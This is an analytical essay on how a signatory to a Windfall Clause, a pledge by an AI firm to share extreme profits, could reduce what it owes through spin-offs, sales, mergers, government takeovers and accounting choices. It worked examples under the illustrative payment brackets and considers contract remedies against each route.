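# Preventing AI firms from evading a Windfall Clause through restructuring or accounting

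## What would a signatory owe, and why might it try to avoid paying?

A Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI firm promises to give away part of its profits if they reach an extreme share of world output. The phrase comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. They worried that advanced AI could make a handful of companies enormously rich while leaving many people without work, and that taxes on those companies would mostly benefit the countries that hosted them, whereas a private promise could send the money anywhere. They offered the clause as one tool among several and wrote that they were "not very confident" anyone should adopt it.

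The signatory is the firm that makes the promise. The other party to the contract is the distributor, a body that receives the money, spends it for the public good and can sue if the signatory does not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a few possible distributors, including a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Signing is voluntary, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect a firm to gain from it through public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will seize or heavily tax its assets.

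What the signatory owes depends on the ratio of its yearly profit to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Profit means income before income taxes, ideally taken from consolidated accounts, which report a parent and the companies it controls as if they were one firm. The GWP estimate would come from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank. A profit of 1% of GWP or more counts, roughly, as a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a share of the world economy to a fixed sum because AI might speed up growth, and a profit that is huge today could be ordinary in a much larger economy.

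### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function is the formula that turns this ratio into a payment. O'Keefe and colleagues give one version, only as an illustration. It works like a progressive income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below are for an economy of $268 trillion, a figure they take from a forecast for 2060.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in a $268 trillion economy | Rate on profit in the bracket | Saved by hiding one more dollar |
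| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $268 billion | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 1% | 1 cent |
| 1% to 10% | $2.68 trillion to $26.8 trillion | 20% | 20 cents |
| above 10% | above $26.8 trillion | 50% | 50 cents |

Written out, with p for profit as a percentage of GWP, the payment (also as a percentage of GWP) is:

- 0 for p up to 0.1
- 0.01 × (p − 0.1) for p between 0.1 and 1
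- 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1) for p between 1 and 10
- 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10) for p above 10

A firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP would owe 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profit. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP (0.009% of GWP), and 20% on profits between 1% and 2% of GWP (0.2% of GWP).

In the second example, a signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060, in an economy of $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, a total of $488.12 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues note that this is more than Americans give to charity in a year. They chose $5 trillion to keep the arithmetic simple and don't claim that it is likely.

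No company had come near such profits when they wrote. In 2018 figures, they found only one firm above the 0.1% line, the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco, whose profits of about $111 billion were 0.129% of GWP. They put Apple, the most profitable technology company, at about 0.06%, although the numbers they cite ($59.5 billion and $85.8 trillion) work out to 0.069%. Both profit figures also appear to be after-tax net income, while the clause is based on pre-tax profit, so both companies' shares of GWP were probably higher.

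These ratios are a poor guide to which firms have crossed the line since, because profits and GWP have both changed. In any year, payments begin when a firm's pre-tax profit passes 0.1 per cent of GWP. In 2018 that was about $86 billion, and the windfall line was about $858 billion. Crossing the first line costs very little. A company with pre-tax profits of $129 billion in the 2018 economy would have owed about $430 million, a third of one per cent of its profit.

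O'Keefe and colleagues do not name a signatory. In a talk in the summer of 2019, O'Keefe said the team had pitched the idea informally at a few places and heard generally positive reactions. The closest precedent they found among AI firms was the "capped-profit" structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, under which investors' returns above a ceiling went to a non-profit. OpenAI also helped fund the project, and it employed O'Keefe by the time the proposal came out.

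### What a hidden dollar saves

In the table's last column, hiding a dollar means leaving it out of the counted profit while shareholders still benefit from it. A firm could defeat most of the clause's purpose by hiding only part of its profit, because most of what it owes is on its highest profits. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP owes 0.209% of GWP, including 0.2 percentage points on the top half of its profit. Hiding that half would cut its payment by about 96%. In the $5 trillion example, hiding the top $2.32 trillion would cut the bill from $488 billion to $24 billion.

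(Tax would take back some of the gain. When the proposal appeared, US law let a corporation deduct charitable gifts worth up to 10% of its taxable income, so a smaller gift could mean a larger tax bill. O'Keefe and colleagues left the interaction with tax for later work.)

Several of their design goals bear on this problem, including transparency. Outsiders should be able to work out easily what a signatory owes and whether it has paid, which avoids disputes and makes the contract easier to enforce. Anyone who understands tax brackets can follow the illustrative function. However, only one of its two inputs comes from a neutral body, while the other comes from the signatory's own books.

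Another goal, called incentive alignment, is that a signatory should always be better off earning more. The function meets this goal because a firm in the 20% bracket keeps 80 cents of every extra dollar. But above the first threshold, reporting earnings honestly always costs the firm money, so it still has a reason to underreport them.

O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted to avoid a cliff, a point at which the total payment suddenly leaps, because firms approaching it would have a clear motive to manoeuvre to stay below it. Under their function, a firm with profits just above 1% of GWP owes hardly more than a firm just below. They acknowledge that the marginal rate jumps from 1% to 20% at that point, but are reassured that the total payment rises smoothly.

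A firm deciding whether to hide another dollar of profit compares the cost of hiding it with the payment due on that dollar, not its total payment. If lawyers, bankers and new subsidiaries cost five cents for each dollar hidden, a firm with profits below 1% of GWP would lose four cents on the dollar, because hiding it saves a payment of only one cent. Above 1%, the payment rises to twenty cents and the firm would gain fifteen. Reported profits would therefore probably cluster just below 1% of GWP. The real incentive to hide profits is probably stronger, because much of the cost of a reorganisation is fixed while the saving grows with every dollar hidden.

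A signatory would also make small payments before the windfall, at a rate of 1%, which is about what a typical large American company already gives away. These payments get the signatory used to paying and give the distributor a reason to set itself up while the stakes are low. They also create evidence that the firm meant the promise to bind it, which would make it harder to argue otherwise later. These reasons seem sensible, but paying in full in the early years is weak evidence that a firm will stay honest, because hiding a dollar of profit saves it only one cent then, compared with twenty cents later.

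A signatory may also want to avoid paying because the promise is far less expensive at signing than when it comes due. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate its cost at signing by assuming that a firm has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion example by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, that comes to about $649 million, somewhat more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low figure is central to their case that directors may lawfully sign, because American courts judge a business decision by what it looked likely to cost when the directors made it. If the windfall comes, the firm will owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and it will already have enjoyed decades of goodwill from signing.

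A signatory would still have some reasons to pay. Governments would be watching a firm that rich, and open evasion might invite the taxes or expropriation that the clause was meant to prevent. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that investors may prefer firms that have not signed, since those firms can offer higher returns. A signatory competing with such firms could come to see evasion as a way to keep up.

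### Ways of not paying

Tax lawyers usually keep the word "evasion" for what is illegal. For a Windfall Clause the useful sense is wider: any arrangement, lawful or not, that cuts the payment without a matching cut in what shareholders gain. The main candidates are these:

- The signatory records the windfall in an affiliate (a parent, subsidiary or sibling company) that never signed.
- It pays the money to shareholders as dividends before it pays the distributor.
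- It sells the AI systems that earn the windfall to a firm outside the clause.
- Another company buys the signatory and moves the profitable business out of the clause's reach.
- The signatory spins off its AI business, giving shares in a new and unbound company to its existing shareholders.
- It makes its profit look smaller, through its spending or its choice of accounting methods.
- A government takes the firm over and does not honour the promise.

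O'Keefe and colleagues address only the first three, and credit a manuscript by the researcher Haydn Belfield for the worry about affiliates. They answer briefly that the contract can cover affiliates, that the law already restricts dividends, and that the proceeds of a sale would themselves count as profit. They add that other means of circumvention "probably remain".

O'Keefe and colleagues do not include acquisitions or spin-offs on their list. This omission matters because splitting a firm lowers the total owed under the brackets. One firm at 2% of GWP owes 0.209% of GWP, while two separate firms at 1% each owe 0.018% between them, and twenty firms at 0.1% each owe nothing. To stop a parent from reducing what it owes by dividing profits among its subsidiaries, O'Keefe and colleagues would add those profits back together, but this would not cover a spun-off company, which is no longer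 a subsidiary.

Accounting comes up in several places but is never treated fully. An endnote to the definition of profit says that signatories' accounting methods need future discussion, chiefly so that the clause does not penalise prudent reinvestment. The discussion of incentive alignment mentions unnecessary capital spending as a way to keep profits artificially low. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said more directly that profits are harder to track than they seem, because firms can spend more or move money around. He had come to favour a trigger based on the firm's market value, which managers have less reason to push down. But as the written proposal notes, a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

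In the 2019 talk, O'Keefe raised the related possibility that firms might come to be run mainly for the benefit of insiders, with shareholders unable to stop them. The gains would then stay inside the company and might never appear as profit. He treated this as a failure of the rule of law more than as an accounting trick.

In the written proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss nationalisation as a danger to the signatory, not as a way to escape the clause. They argue that a promise to share profits worldwide could make seizure less likely, especially by foreign governments, but concede that signing might instead make a firm a target. They do not address what a government would owe after taking over a signatory.

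A better contract could block some of these routes more effectively than others. The shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), separates legal means of circumvention, such as contractual loopholes and "strategic accounting practices", from deliberate refusal to meet the obligation. A firm that uses a loophole can say that it has kept its word, so the remedy is to draft the contract better beforehand. If a firm openly refuses to pay what it owes, the remedy depends on whether courts can still compel a company that may by then be among the most powerful organisations in the world. According to the paper, careful drafting could deal with part of the problem of legal circumvention, but the clause alone probably could not solve the problem of deliberate refusal.

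Doubts about whether signatories will pay could do harm long before any payment is due. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled firms that can develop AI faster by cutting back on safety. They found that a pledge to share the prize leads firms to take more care because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. This works only if rivals believe the pledge, because a firm that expects the winner to keep everything has as much reason to cut corners as it had before anyone signed.

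## Whose profits count after a reorganisation, a sale or a state takeover?

A contract binds the company that signed it, which may be part of a larger corporate group. Suppose a signatory builds an AI system worth trillions and licenses it cheaply to a sister company, which collects the revenue from customers. The signatory reports modest profits, while the shareholders of the common parent receive the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a corporate inversion, in which an American company puts itself under a foreign parent to cut its tax bill.

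Under one proposal, the parent company would sign the clause, which would also cover its subsidiaries wherever they earn their money, and the payment would be based on the whole group's combined profits. Moving profit between subsidiaries would then not change the payment. Corporate groups already do much of this calculation when they prepare consolidated accounts.

The parent company has to sign, because consolidated accounts cover only the company that prepares them and its subsidiaries. A promise by Google DeepMind alone would not cover the rest of Alphabet. A firm can also come under a new parent after signing. In 2015 Google became a subsidiary of Alphabet, a company created for the purpose, under a Delaware rule that required no shareholder vote. If Google had signed a Windfall Clause in 2014, its accounts would have left out any business that Alphabet later started outside Google.

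The clause is harder to apply when a founder personally controls two companies. There is no parent company, so nobody has to prepare combined accounts. The clause would need its own definition of an affiliate, and the distributor would need a right to see both companies' books.

### Where consolidation stops

A company consolidates another company in its accounts when it controls it, which usually means holding a majority of the votes. But American and international rules can also require consolidation without majority ownership. Under the American rules for "variable interest entities", a firm must consolidate an entity, even one in which it owns no shares, if it directs the activities that matter most to the entity's results and stands to gain or lose significantly from those results. Chinese technology groups such as Alibaba consolidate some companies that they control only by contract.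 Where a firm has influence but not control, typically with a stake of 20% to 50%, it records only its share of the profit.

Meta does not consolidate the venture building its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, on the ground that it does not direct the activities that matter most. In October 2025 Meta announced that the project would cost about $27 billion, and that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. Meta manages the construction, will rent the site on an initial four-year lease and has guaranteed part of its value to the investors. The purpose is to keep debt off Meta's books, and a data centre's landlord is unlikely to earn a windfall. But the same consolidation test would apply to a venture that owned a valuable model.

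If such a venture earned 2% of GWP and a signatory held 20% of it, the signatory would report 0.4% of GWP and owe 0.003% of GWP, compared with 0.209% if it consolidated the venture. The lower payment would be evasion if the signatory's shareholders also owned the other 80%, but not necessarily if outsiders owned it, because the shareholders would then have given up four-fifths of the profit.

### Spin-offs

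A spin-off produces that result, because the same shareholders own the same assets through two companies instead of one. Neither company controls the other and they have no common parent, so there is no group whose profits the clause could add together.

If a firm with profits equal to 2% of GWP splits into two equal, independent firms, the total payment falls by about 91%, from 0.209% of GWP to 0.018%. In the $268 trillion economy that O'Keefe and colleagues use for 2060, that is a drop from $560 billion to $48 billion. This assumes that the clause binds the new company too. If it doesn't, only the old company pays, and it owes $24 billion, or nothing if all the profit came from an AI business that moved to the new company.

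A company could spin off a business worth 3% of gross world product without adding anything to its counted profits. Under American accounting rules, a company that spins off a business to its shareholders in proportion to their holdings removes it from its accounts at book value and records no gain. Book value is the amount the accounts show for the assets. It can be very low for AI developed in-house, because American firms must generally treat research and development as an expense when they incur it.

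Under international rules, by contrast, the company records the distribution at market value and books the difference from book value as profit. On a gain of 3% of GWP, the signatory would owe 0.409% of GWP under the clause, although it would have received no cash to pay it. The signatory could avoid this payment in two ways. The international rule does not apply if the same person controls the business before and after the distribution, as a founder with most of the votes might. Companies also usually report separately the results of a business they are disposing of, below the line for pre-tax profit from continuing operations, so a clause based on that line could miss the gain.

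The leading American labs would use the American rules anyway. Of the manoeuvres considered here, the spin-off seems to need only a board that wants it, since the company doesn't have to find a buyer or agree a price, and shareholders lose nothing.

### Selling the AI

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a sale to a firm that never signed the clause, and they think the clause would still work. Suppose AI assets will bring in $X trillion, of which two-thirds would go to the distributor and one-third to shareholders. The sale price is itself profit, so the clause applies to it too. Shareholders would therefore lose on any sale below $X trillion, not just below $X/3 trillion, and directors who accepted less than $X trillion would be failing in their duty to them.

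Suppose the clause takes a fraction t of profit whether the firm keeps its assets or sells them. Keeping them leaves shareholders with (1 − t)X, where X is the profit from keeping them, and selling them at price P leaves (1 − t)P, so selling is worthwhile only if P is at least X. For this result to hold, both sides must know what the assets are worth, the signatory must receive the money, and t must be the same in both cases. A signatory can arrange for each of these conditions to fail.

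A signatory can reduce its expected obligation by selling a research project at a fair price before anyone knows what the project will earn. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of producing a one-year profit of 3% of GWP and otherwise produces nothing. Ignoring discounting, a fair price is 0.03% of GWP. If the signatory has little other profit, that is below the 0.1% threshold and it owes nothing on the sale. If it had kept the project, it would have had a 1% chance of owing 0.409% of GWP, an expected cost of about 0.004%. In the 2018 economy, the project would sell for about $26 billion, and selling it to a buyer not bound by the clause would save about $3.5 billion in expected payments, which the buyer and seller could split. A firm may also do this unintentionally. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, includes the case of a developer that unknowingly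 puts its future windfall beyond the distributor's reach.

A merger gets round the argument differently. When a buyer acquires a whole company and pays in its own shares, those shares go straight to the target's shareholders. The signatory receives nothing and books no gain, so there is no sale price for the clause to count. (If the signatory sold its assets for shares and held the shares itself, it would book a gain in the usual way.)

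The brackets also give a signatory a reason to license its technology for yearly royalties rather than sell it outright. A firm that books a gain of 3% of GWP in one year owes 0.409% of GWP. If it books the gain as 1% a year for three years, it owes 0.027% in total, about 93% less. Accounting rules limit this a little, since a firm may have to book a fixed fee for finished software as soon as the customer can use it, even if the cash arrives later. But firms generally book royalties that depend on use as the use occurs.

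### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

AI firms already make deals that combine an early sale with a licence. In December 2025 Groq, a designer of AI chips, announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia and that its founder, president and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq continued to operate under a new chief executive. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion.

Nothing suggests that the parties had anything like a Windfall Clause in mind. But if Groq had been a signatory, the clause would have stayed with Groq while much of what might earn a windfall went to Nvidia. Even if Groq had booked the full $20 billion as profit in one year, that profit would have been far below the threshold for any payment. Extending the clause to licences as well as sales would help when technology is transferred, but much less when staff move, because an employer's promise to a distributor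 does not bind its engineers, who can usually resign and work elsewhere.

### What directors owe to shareholders

The duty that O'Keefe and colleagues rely on protects shareholders, and the distributor is not a shareholder. The duty stops directors from selling the AI too cheaply, but it does not prevent a spin-off or share-for-share merger that benefits shareholders at the distributor's expense, and may encourage one. For instance, when directors of a Delaware company sell control for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available, and a bidder who expects to escape the clause can afford to pay more than one who expects to honour it.

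O'Keefe and colleagues argue, however, that if signing the clause was a reasonable business decision, Delaware law does not later require directors to breach it because it has become expensive. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic uses, must also weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Both points give directors room to pay, but they don't give the distributor a veto over a lawful reorganisation.

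O'Keefe and colleagues also mention two legal doctrines that might be used against an abusive transfer. One is fraudulent conveyance, which lets creditors challenge transfers that put assets out of their reach. It would be most useful once the signatory already owes a great deal. In an early spin-off, the promise might be worth only about $649 million, their estimate of its value at signing, and a large firm could show that it had kept plenty of assets to cover that.

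The other doctrine is the duty to perform a contract in good faith, which American law reads into contracts generally. English courts rarely do so, as *England & Wales & Windfalls* explains, which matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. If the parties write the duty in, lower courts may read it as requiring loyalty to the contract's common purpose, which could stop a developer from moving its AI to another company in the group. But in the only case on a written duty that the Court of Appeal had considered in the previous decade, the court confined the duty to two specific parts of the contract. If the Supreme Court held that good faith did not forbid a sale that was financially good for shareholders, the shareholders might be able to force such a sale.

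### When an unbound firm buys the signatory

A purchase of the whole company does not normally cancel its contracts. The signatory usually survives as a subsidiary and still owes what it promised, but it now has a parent that promised nothing. (Terms that would make the buyer take on the promise belong with the other contractual remedies.)

Suppose the buyer earns 0.9% of GWP and the signatory earns 0.2%, on which the signatory alone would owe 0.001% of GWP. If the clause counts the profits of all affiliates, the two together earn 1.1% and the bill rises to 0.029%, 29 times as much, although neither business earns more. This would protect the distributor well, but it would also put off buyers, including those with no interest in evasion, and so lower the price the signatory's investors could expect. A young company whose investors expect to sell it might refuse to sign on those terms.

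Leaving out the buyer's other profits is fairer to the buyer, but someone must then decide which profits came from the AI. The original proposal avoids this question by counting all of a signatory's profit. After a takeover, the buyer might use the signatory's model to improve its search engine, sell more advertising and cut its own staff costs. None of the resulting profit would be labelled as AI profit, and the buyer would set the prices its divisions charged one another. The distributor could ask for an independent valuer, but the valuer would have to estimate how much the buyer would have earned without the model, which nobody can observe.

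I think counting the whole group's profits is the better rule for a large signatory, since few firms could afford to buy it. The choice is less clear for a small one.

### When the state steps in

A government that wants a share of an AI windfall can buy into the company, seize its assets or tax it. Each affects the Windfall Clause differently.

If a government buys shares, the company remains the same legal person and is still bound by its promise. The distributor is a creditor, so it is paid before all shareholders, including the government. At profits of 2% of GWP, the distributor would receive 0.209% of GWP, leaving 1.791% before tax. A 5% public stake would be entitled to about 0.09% of GWP and a 50% stake to about 0.9%. Either amount would come out of the other shareholders' portion. A government with half the votes would be a danger because it would gain about 0.1% of GWP a year if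 the company stopped paying the distributor, and it would also control the courts' budget and the law.

Buying control of the company without its consent would be difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues note that boards often use "poison pills" to dilute an unwelcome buyer's stake once it reaches 10% to 15% of the shares. Alphabet's share structure makes it impossible to buy control on the market.

If the government takes the assets instead, the signatory is still bound by the clause but loses the means of paying. The US Constitution requires just compensation for property taken for public use. Any compensation the signatory received above the assets' book value would probably count as profit, so the clause would take a share, as it would after a sale. The distributor probably could not claim anything for the years of payments it had lost, because its position would be much like that of the customer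 in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). The customer had a valuable contract to buy steel from a company whose output the government requisitioned during the First World War, and it sued for its loss. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so the customer received nothing.

A claim against a state that took over an AI firm would also face sovereign immunity, the rule that courts cannot hear a claim against a state unless the state or the law allows it. The United States allows claims for money over takings and over its own contracts, but the firm, rather than the government, would be party to the Windfall Clause. American courts can hear some claims against foreign states over commercial activity and over property seized in breach of international law. But in *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021), the Supreme Court held that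 the exception for seized property does not cover a state's taking from its own nationals. A foreign government that seized a domestic AI firm would therefore be unlikely to lose its immunity under that exception.

Taxation leaves both the company and the contract in place. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override a tax, and they worry about firms having to pay twice. Because the clause counts profit before income tax, a new tax on the windfall would not reduce what the signatory owed under the clause, and the two together could take most of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the clause, but that a badly designed national one should not. The signatory would apply to an independent body, which would decide whether a tax qualified. A signatory would have a reason to apply whenever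 the tax was cheaper than the clause.

### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

American politicians and AI companies discussed public ownership in 2026. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April. Under the version that Fortune (2026) described in June, AI companies would voluntarily donate stock to the federal government, with industry estimates ranging from 1% to 5%. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed 5% by July, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

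Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50%, ten times as much. Altman met him in early June and said he liked the general idea but could not support 50%, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press. On June 18 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, the threshold Mollenkamp gives in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and said that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

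Calling the transfer a tax matters legally because a government does not have to compensate people for an ordinary tax. Opponents would no doubt argue that taking half of a company's stock is a seizure rather than a tax. The bill would also force large companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest, so that the public received a stake in the AI. If Alphabet had signed a Windfall Clause, this legally required spin-off would move its AI profits into a company outside Alphabet's accounts.

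None of these plans had taken effect by the autumn. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Mollenkamp thought it unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. President Trump said in July that AI companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country", but gave no details (Chow, 2026). In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical blog post, still discussed a government AI fund as an idea in circulation. The government does have a precedent, having acquired a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

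### A national takeover and a promise to the world

Sanders's fund would pay Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause largely to avoid that outcome. Other countries would have to tax the benefits themselves, and not all of them could. On this view, a national takeover defeats the clause's purpose even if the money is well spent, because it leaves out the people who have no other claim to the profits. A takeover might also make cooperation harder. Quartz compared a US stake in OpenAI or Anthropic to Huawei's ties to the Chinese government, which led the United States to distrust the company.

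The first argument for the opposing view is legitimacy, since voters can remove a government that spends a windfall badly but not a distributor chosen by a company. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that democratic measures are often more legitimate than private ones, that states may be better at collecting the money, and that the clause was never meant to replace taxation. A public stake would also spread the gains beyond the existing shareholders, which was part of the clause's purpose. Finally, a firm can only promise what it has, so it does not break its promise if a government lawfully takes half the company.

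That last point excuses the firm, but people abroad still do not get the money. For them, the form of the takeover matters more than its size. A government could own half of a signatory without affecting the distributor's payments, but seizing a single AI division could end them.

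## How could accounting shrink the profit, and what does corporate tax avoidance show?

A signatory that keeps its AI business can still owe less by reporting a smaller profit. Profit is revenue minus costs, and managers have to estimate many of the costs and decide which year they belong to. Two firms with identical businesses can therefore report different profits without breaking any rules.

A firm can lower its reported profit by spending money or by changing only its accounts. Money wasted on a useless building is lost to shareholders as well as to the distributor. An accounting change costs shareholders almost nothing, so it is the more attractive method.

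### Real spending

Unnecessary capital spending, the example O'Keefe and colleagues give, lowers profit only slowly. A firm that buys a $100 billion data centre spreads the cost, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use it. With a ten-year life, profit falls by $10 billion a year. Research spending lowers profit faster, because American firms generally count it as a cost immediately. A signatory could rent computing power for an extra training run in December and subtract the whole cost from that year's profit.

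Suppose the clause takes 20 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Spending a dollar on research lowers profit by a dollar, so it costs shareholders only 80 cents, but they also keep only 80 cents of each dollar the research later earns. They come out ahead only if the research earns more than it cost, as would be true without a clause. Firms have an incentive to waste money when the rate will be lower by the time the returns arrive. A firm that spends when the rate is 20% and collects when it is 1% breaks even on a project that returns 81 cents on the dollar.

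A clause could disallow unnecessary spending, but someone would have to decide which investments were necessary. A strict rule could also discourage the prudent reinvestment that O'Keefe and colleagues want to protect.

### The life of a server

Depreciation depends on how long a firm expects its equipment to last. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if the firm expects it to last four years, but only $5,000 a year if the firm expects it to last eight.

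At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Amazon (2026) reported that the change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion. A Windfall Clause counts profit before tax, so the relevant figure is $1.4 billion. Amazon was not bound by such a clause, but a reduction of that size would save a signatory $280 million in the 20% bracket or $14 million in the 1% bracket.

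Meta did the opposite in the same month, raising the life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years. Meta (2025) expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the final effect at $2.92 billion less depreciation and $2.59 billion more net income. Microsoft extended the lives of data-centre assets in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

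The investor Michael Burry has accused the big technology firms of assuming too long a life for their equipment, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026) doubts this in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, because accounting rules define an asset's life as the period for which the company expects to use it, so companies with different replacement plans can properly choose different lives. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the difference in annual depreciation between it and companies that keep servers longer. A company that assumes too long a life will also have to explain a loss when it retires the equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided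 to retire.

If Amazon and Meta can defend opposite changes in the same month, a distributor would struggle to prove that a signatory's four-year life was dishonest.

Burry complains that profits look too high, but a distributor would worry that they look too low. Investors usually like high profits, so the risk of disappointing them somewhat discourages companies from understating profits. But companies already publish "adjusted" profits that leave out certain costs, so a signatory could show investors the adjusted figure and send the distributor the lower official one.

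A shorter depreciation life only moves costs between years. A signatory with $1 trillion of new servers, in the 20% bracket throughout, would record $200 billion of depreciation a year over five years, or $250 billion a year over four. By choosing four, it saves $10 billion a year for four years, then pays an extra $40 billion in the fifth, when it has no depreciation left to record. At the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use, the delay is worth about $7 billion today. If the firm is in a lower bracket by the fifth year, some or all of the saving is permanent. A firm that buys more servers every year can also keep postponing the extra payment.

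The contract could fix the useful life of each kind of equipment in advance, as many tax systems do. The schedule would go out of date as hardware changed, but neither side could adjust it to suit itself.

### Other estimates

Paying employees in shares counts as an expense even though no cash leaves the firm. Under American rules, a company generally values the shares when it grants them and records that value as an expense while the employee earns them. Amazon records about half of most awards in the first year. A signatory could therefore lower its profit by granting more shares in a windfall year. This would dilute existing shareholders, who would object unless they were also the employees receiving the new shares.

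The rule limits how much an ordinary stock award can reduce the counted profit, because a rise in the share price after the grant does not increase the expense. Such gains can be large. Options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 were eventually worth more than $5.3 billion before tax. But the expense on awards settled in cash does rise with the share price. Amazon, for example, revalues those awards at the end of every reporting period until it pays them. If a signatory switched to cash-settled awards before a windfall, its rising share price would itself reduce the counted profit.

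A provision is a cost that a firm records now for something it expects to pay later. Amazon recorded about $2.7 billion of estimated severance costs in 2025, mainly for planned job cuts. Meta (2026) recorded $2.4 billion of charges for legal proceedings in one quarter. American rules let a firm record a legal loss only if it is probable and can be reasonably estimated, but a signatory could argue that powerful AI had exposed it to enormous future claims. It could record the cost in a year of very high profit and reverse it in a poor year if the claims never came. Few outsiders could say that the original estimate was unreasonable.

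The choice of accounting standard can also raise or lower reported profit. International rules require a firm to treat some development spending as an asset, which raises profit at first. They also require it to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately. American rules do not require separate depreciation, and Cooper thinks early depreciation of AI infrastructure may be too low as a result. Large American companies have little choice of standard, but a signatory that acquired a foreign parent might have more. A clause could name the rules in force on the day of signing, but the firm would then have to keep a second set of calculations once the rules changed.

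Even under one accounting standard, the size of the profit depends on which line of the accounts a clause uses. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's operating income rose 18% while its net income fell 83%, because of a one-time, non-cash tax charge (Meta, 2025). A clause based on profit before tax would exclude that kind of charge, but it would include gains on investments, which operating income leaves out. Amazon had $15.2 billion of other income in 2025. About $5.6 billion of that came mainly from converting some of its loan notes in the AI company Anthropic into shares, which moved gains that had built up elsewhere in the accounts into profit. Another $7.7 billion came mostly from rises in the price of its Anthropic shares. A signatory that could choose when to convert such notes could choose the year in which the gain counted.

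### Why uneven profits cost more

Because the clause's brackets apply to each year separately, a firm pays less if it spreads its profit evenly across years. Earning 1% of GWP in each of two years, instead of 2% in one year and nothing in the next, cuts the total payment from 0.209% of GWP to 0.018%, the same saving as splitting the firm in two. This makes all methods of shifting income or costs between years more valuable to the firm, even those that leave total profit unchanged.

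Multi-year averaging would remove most of this reward for smoothing profit. Each year the firm would average its profit as a share of GWP over, say, the last five years, and apply the brackets to that average. A firm that earned 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in other years would owe 0.003% a year for five years, or 0.015% in total. If it instead earned 1% in each of two successive years, it would owe 0.014% in total. Smoothing would therefore save almost nothing, but the distributor would receive only 0.015% of GWP from the firm with the single 2% year, compared with 0.209% without averaging.

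Averaging also delays payment from a firm whose windfall lasts. The next table shows this for a firm whose profit jumps from zero to 2% of GWP and stays there.

| Year of the windfall | Five-year average, % of GWP | Owed on the average, % of GWP | Owed on that year's profit, % of GWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.209 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.049 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.129 | 0.209 |
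| 5 | 2.0 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| Total | | 0.397 | 1.045 |

The distributor would receive 62% less over the five years, when people who had lost their jobs to AI might need the money most. If the profits then stopped, the firm would still owe 0.188% of GWP over the next four years, but it might be insolvent by then. Lower thresholds would bring in more money, but firms with steady profits would also have to pay more.

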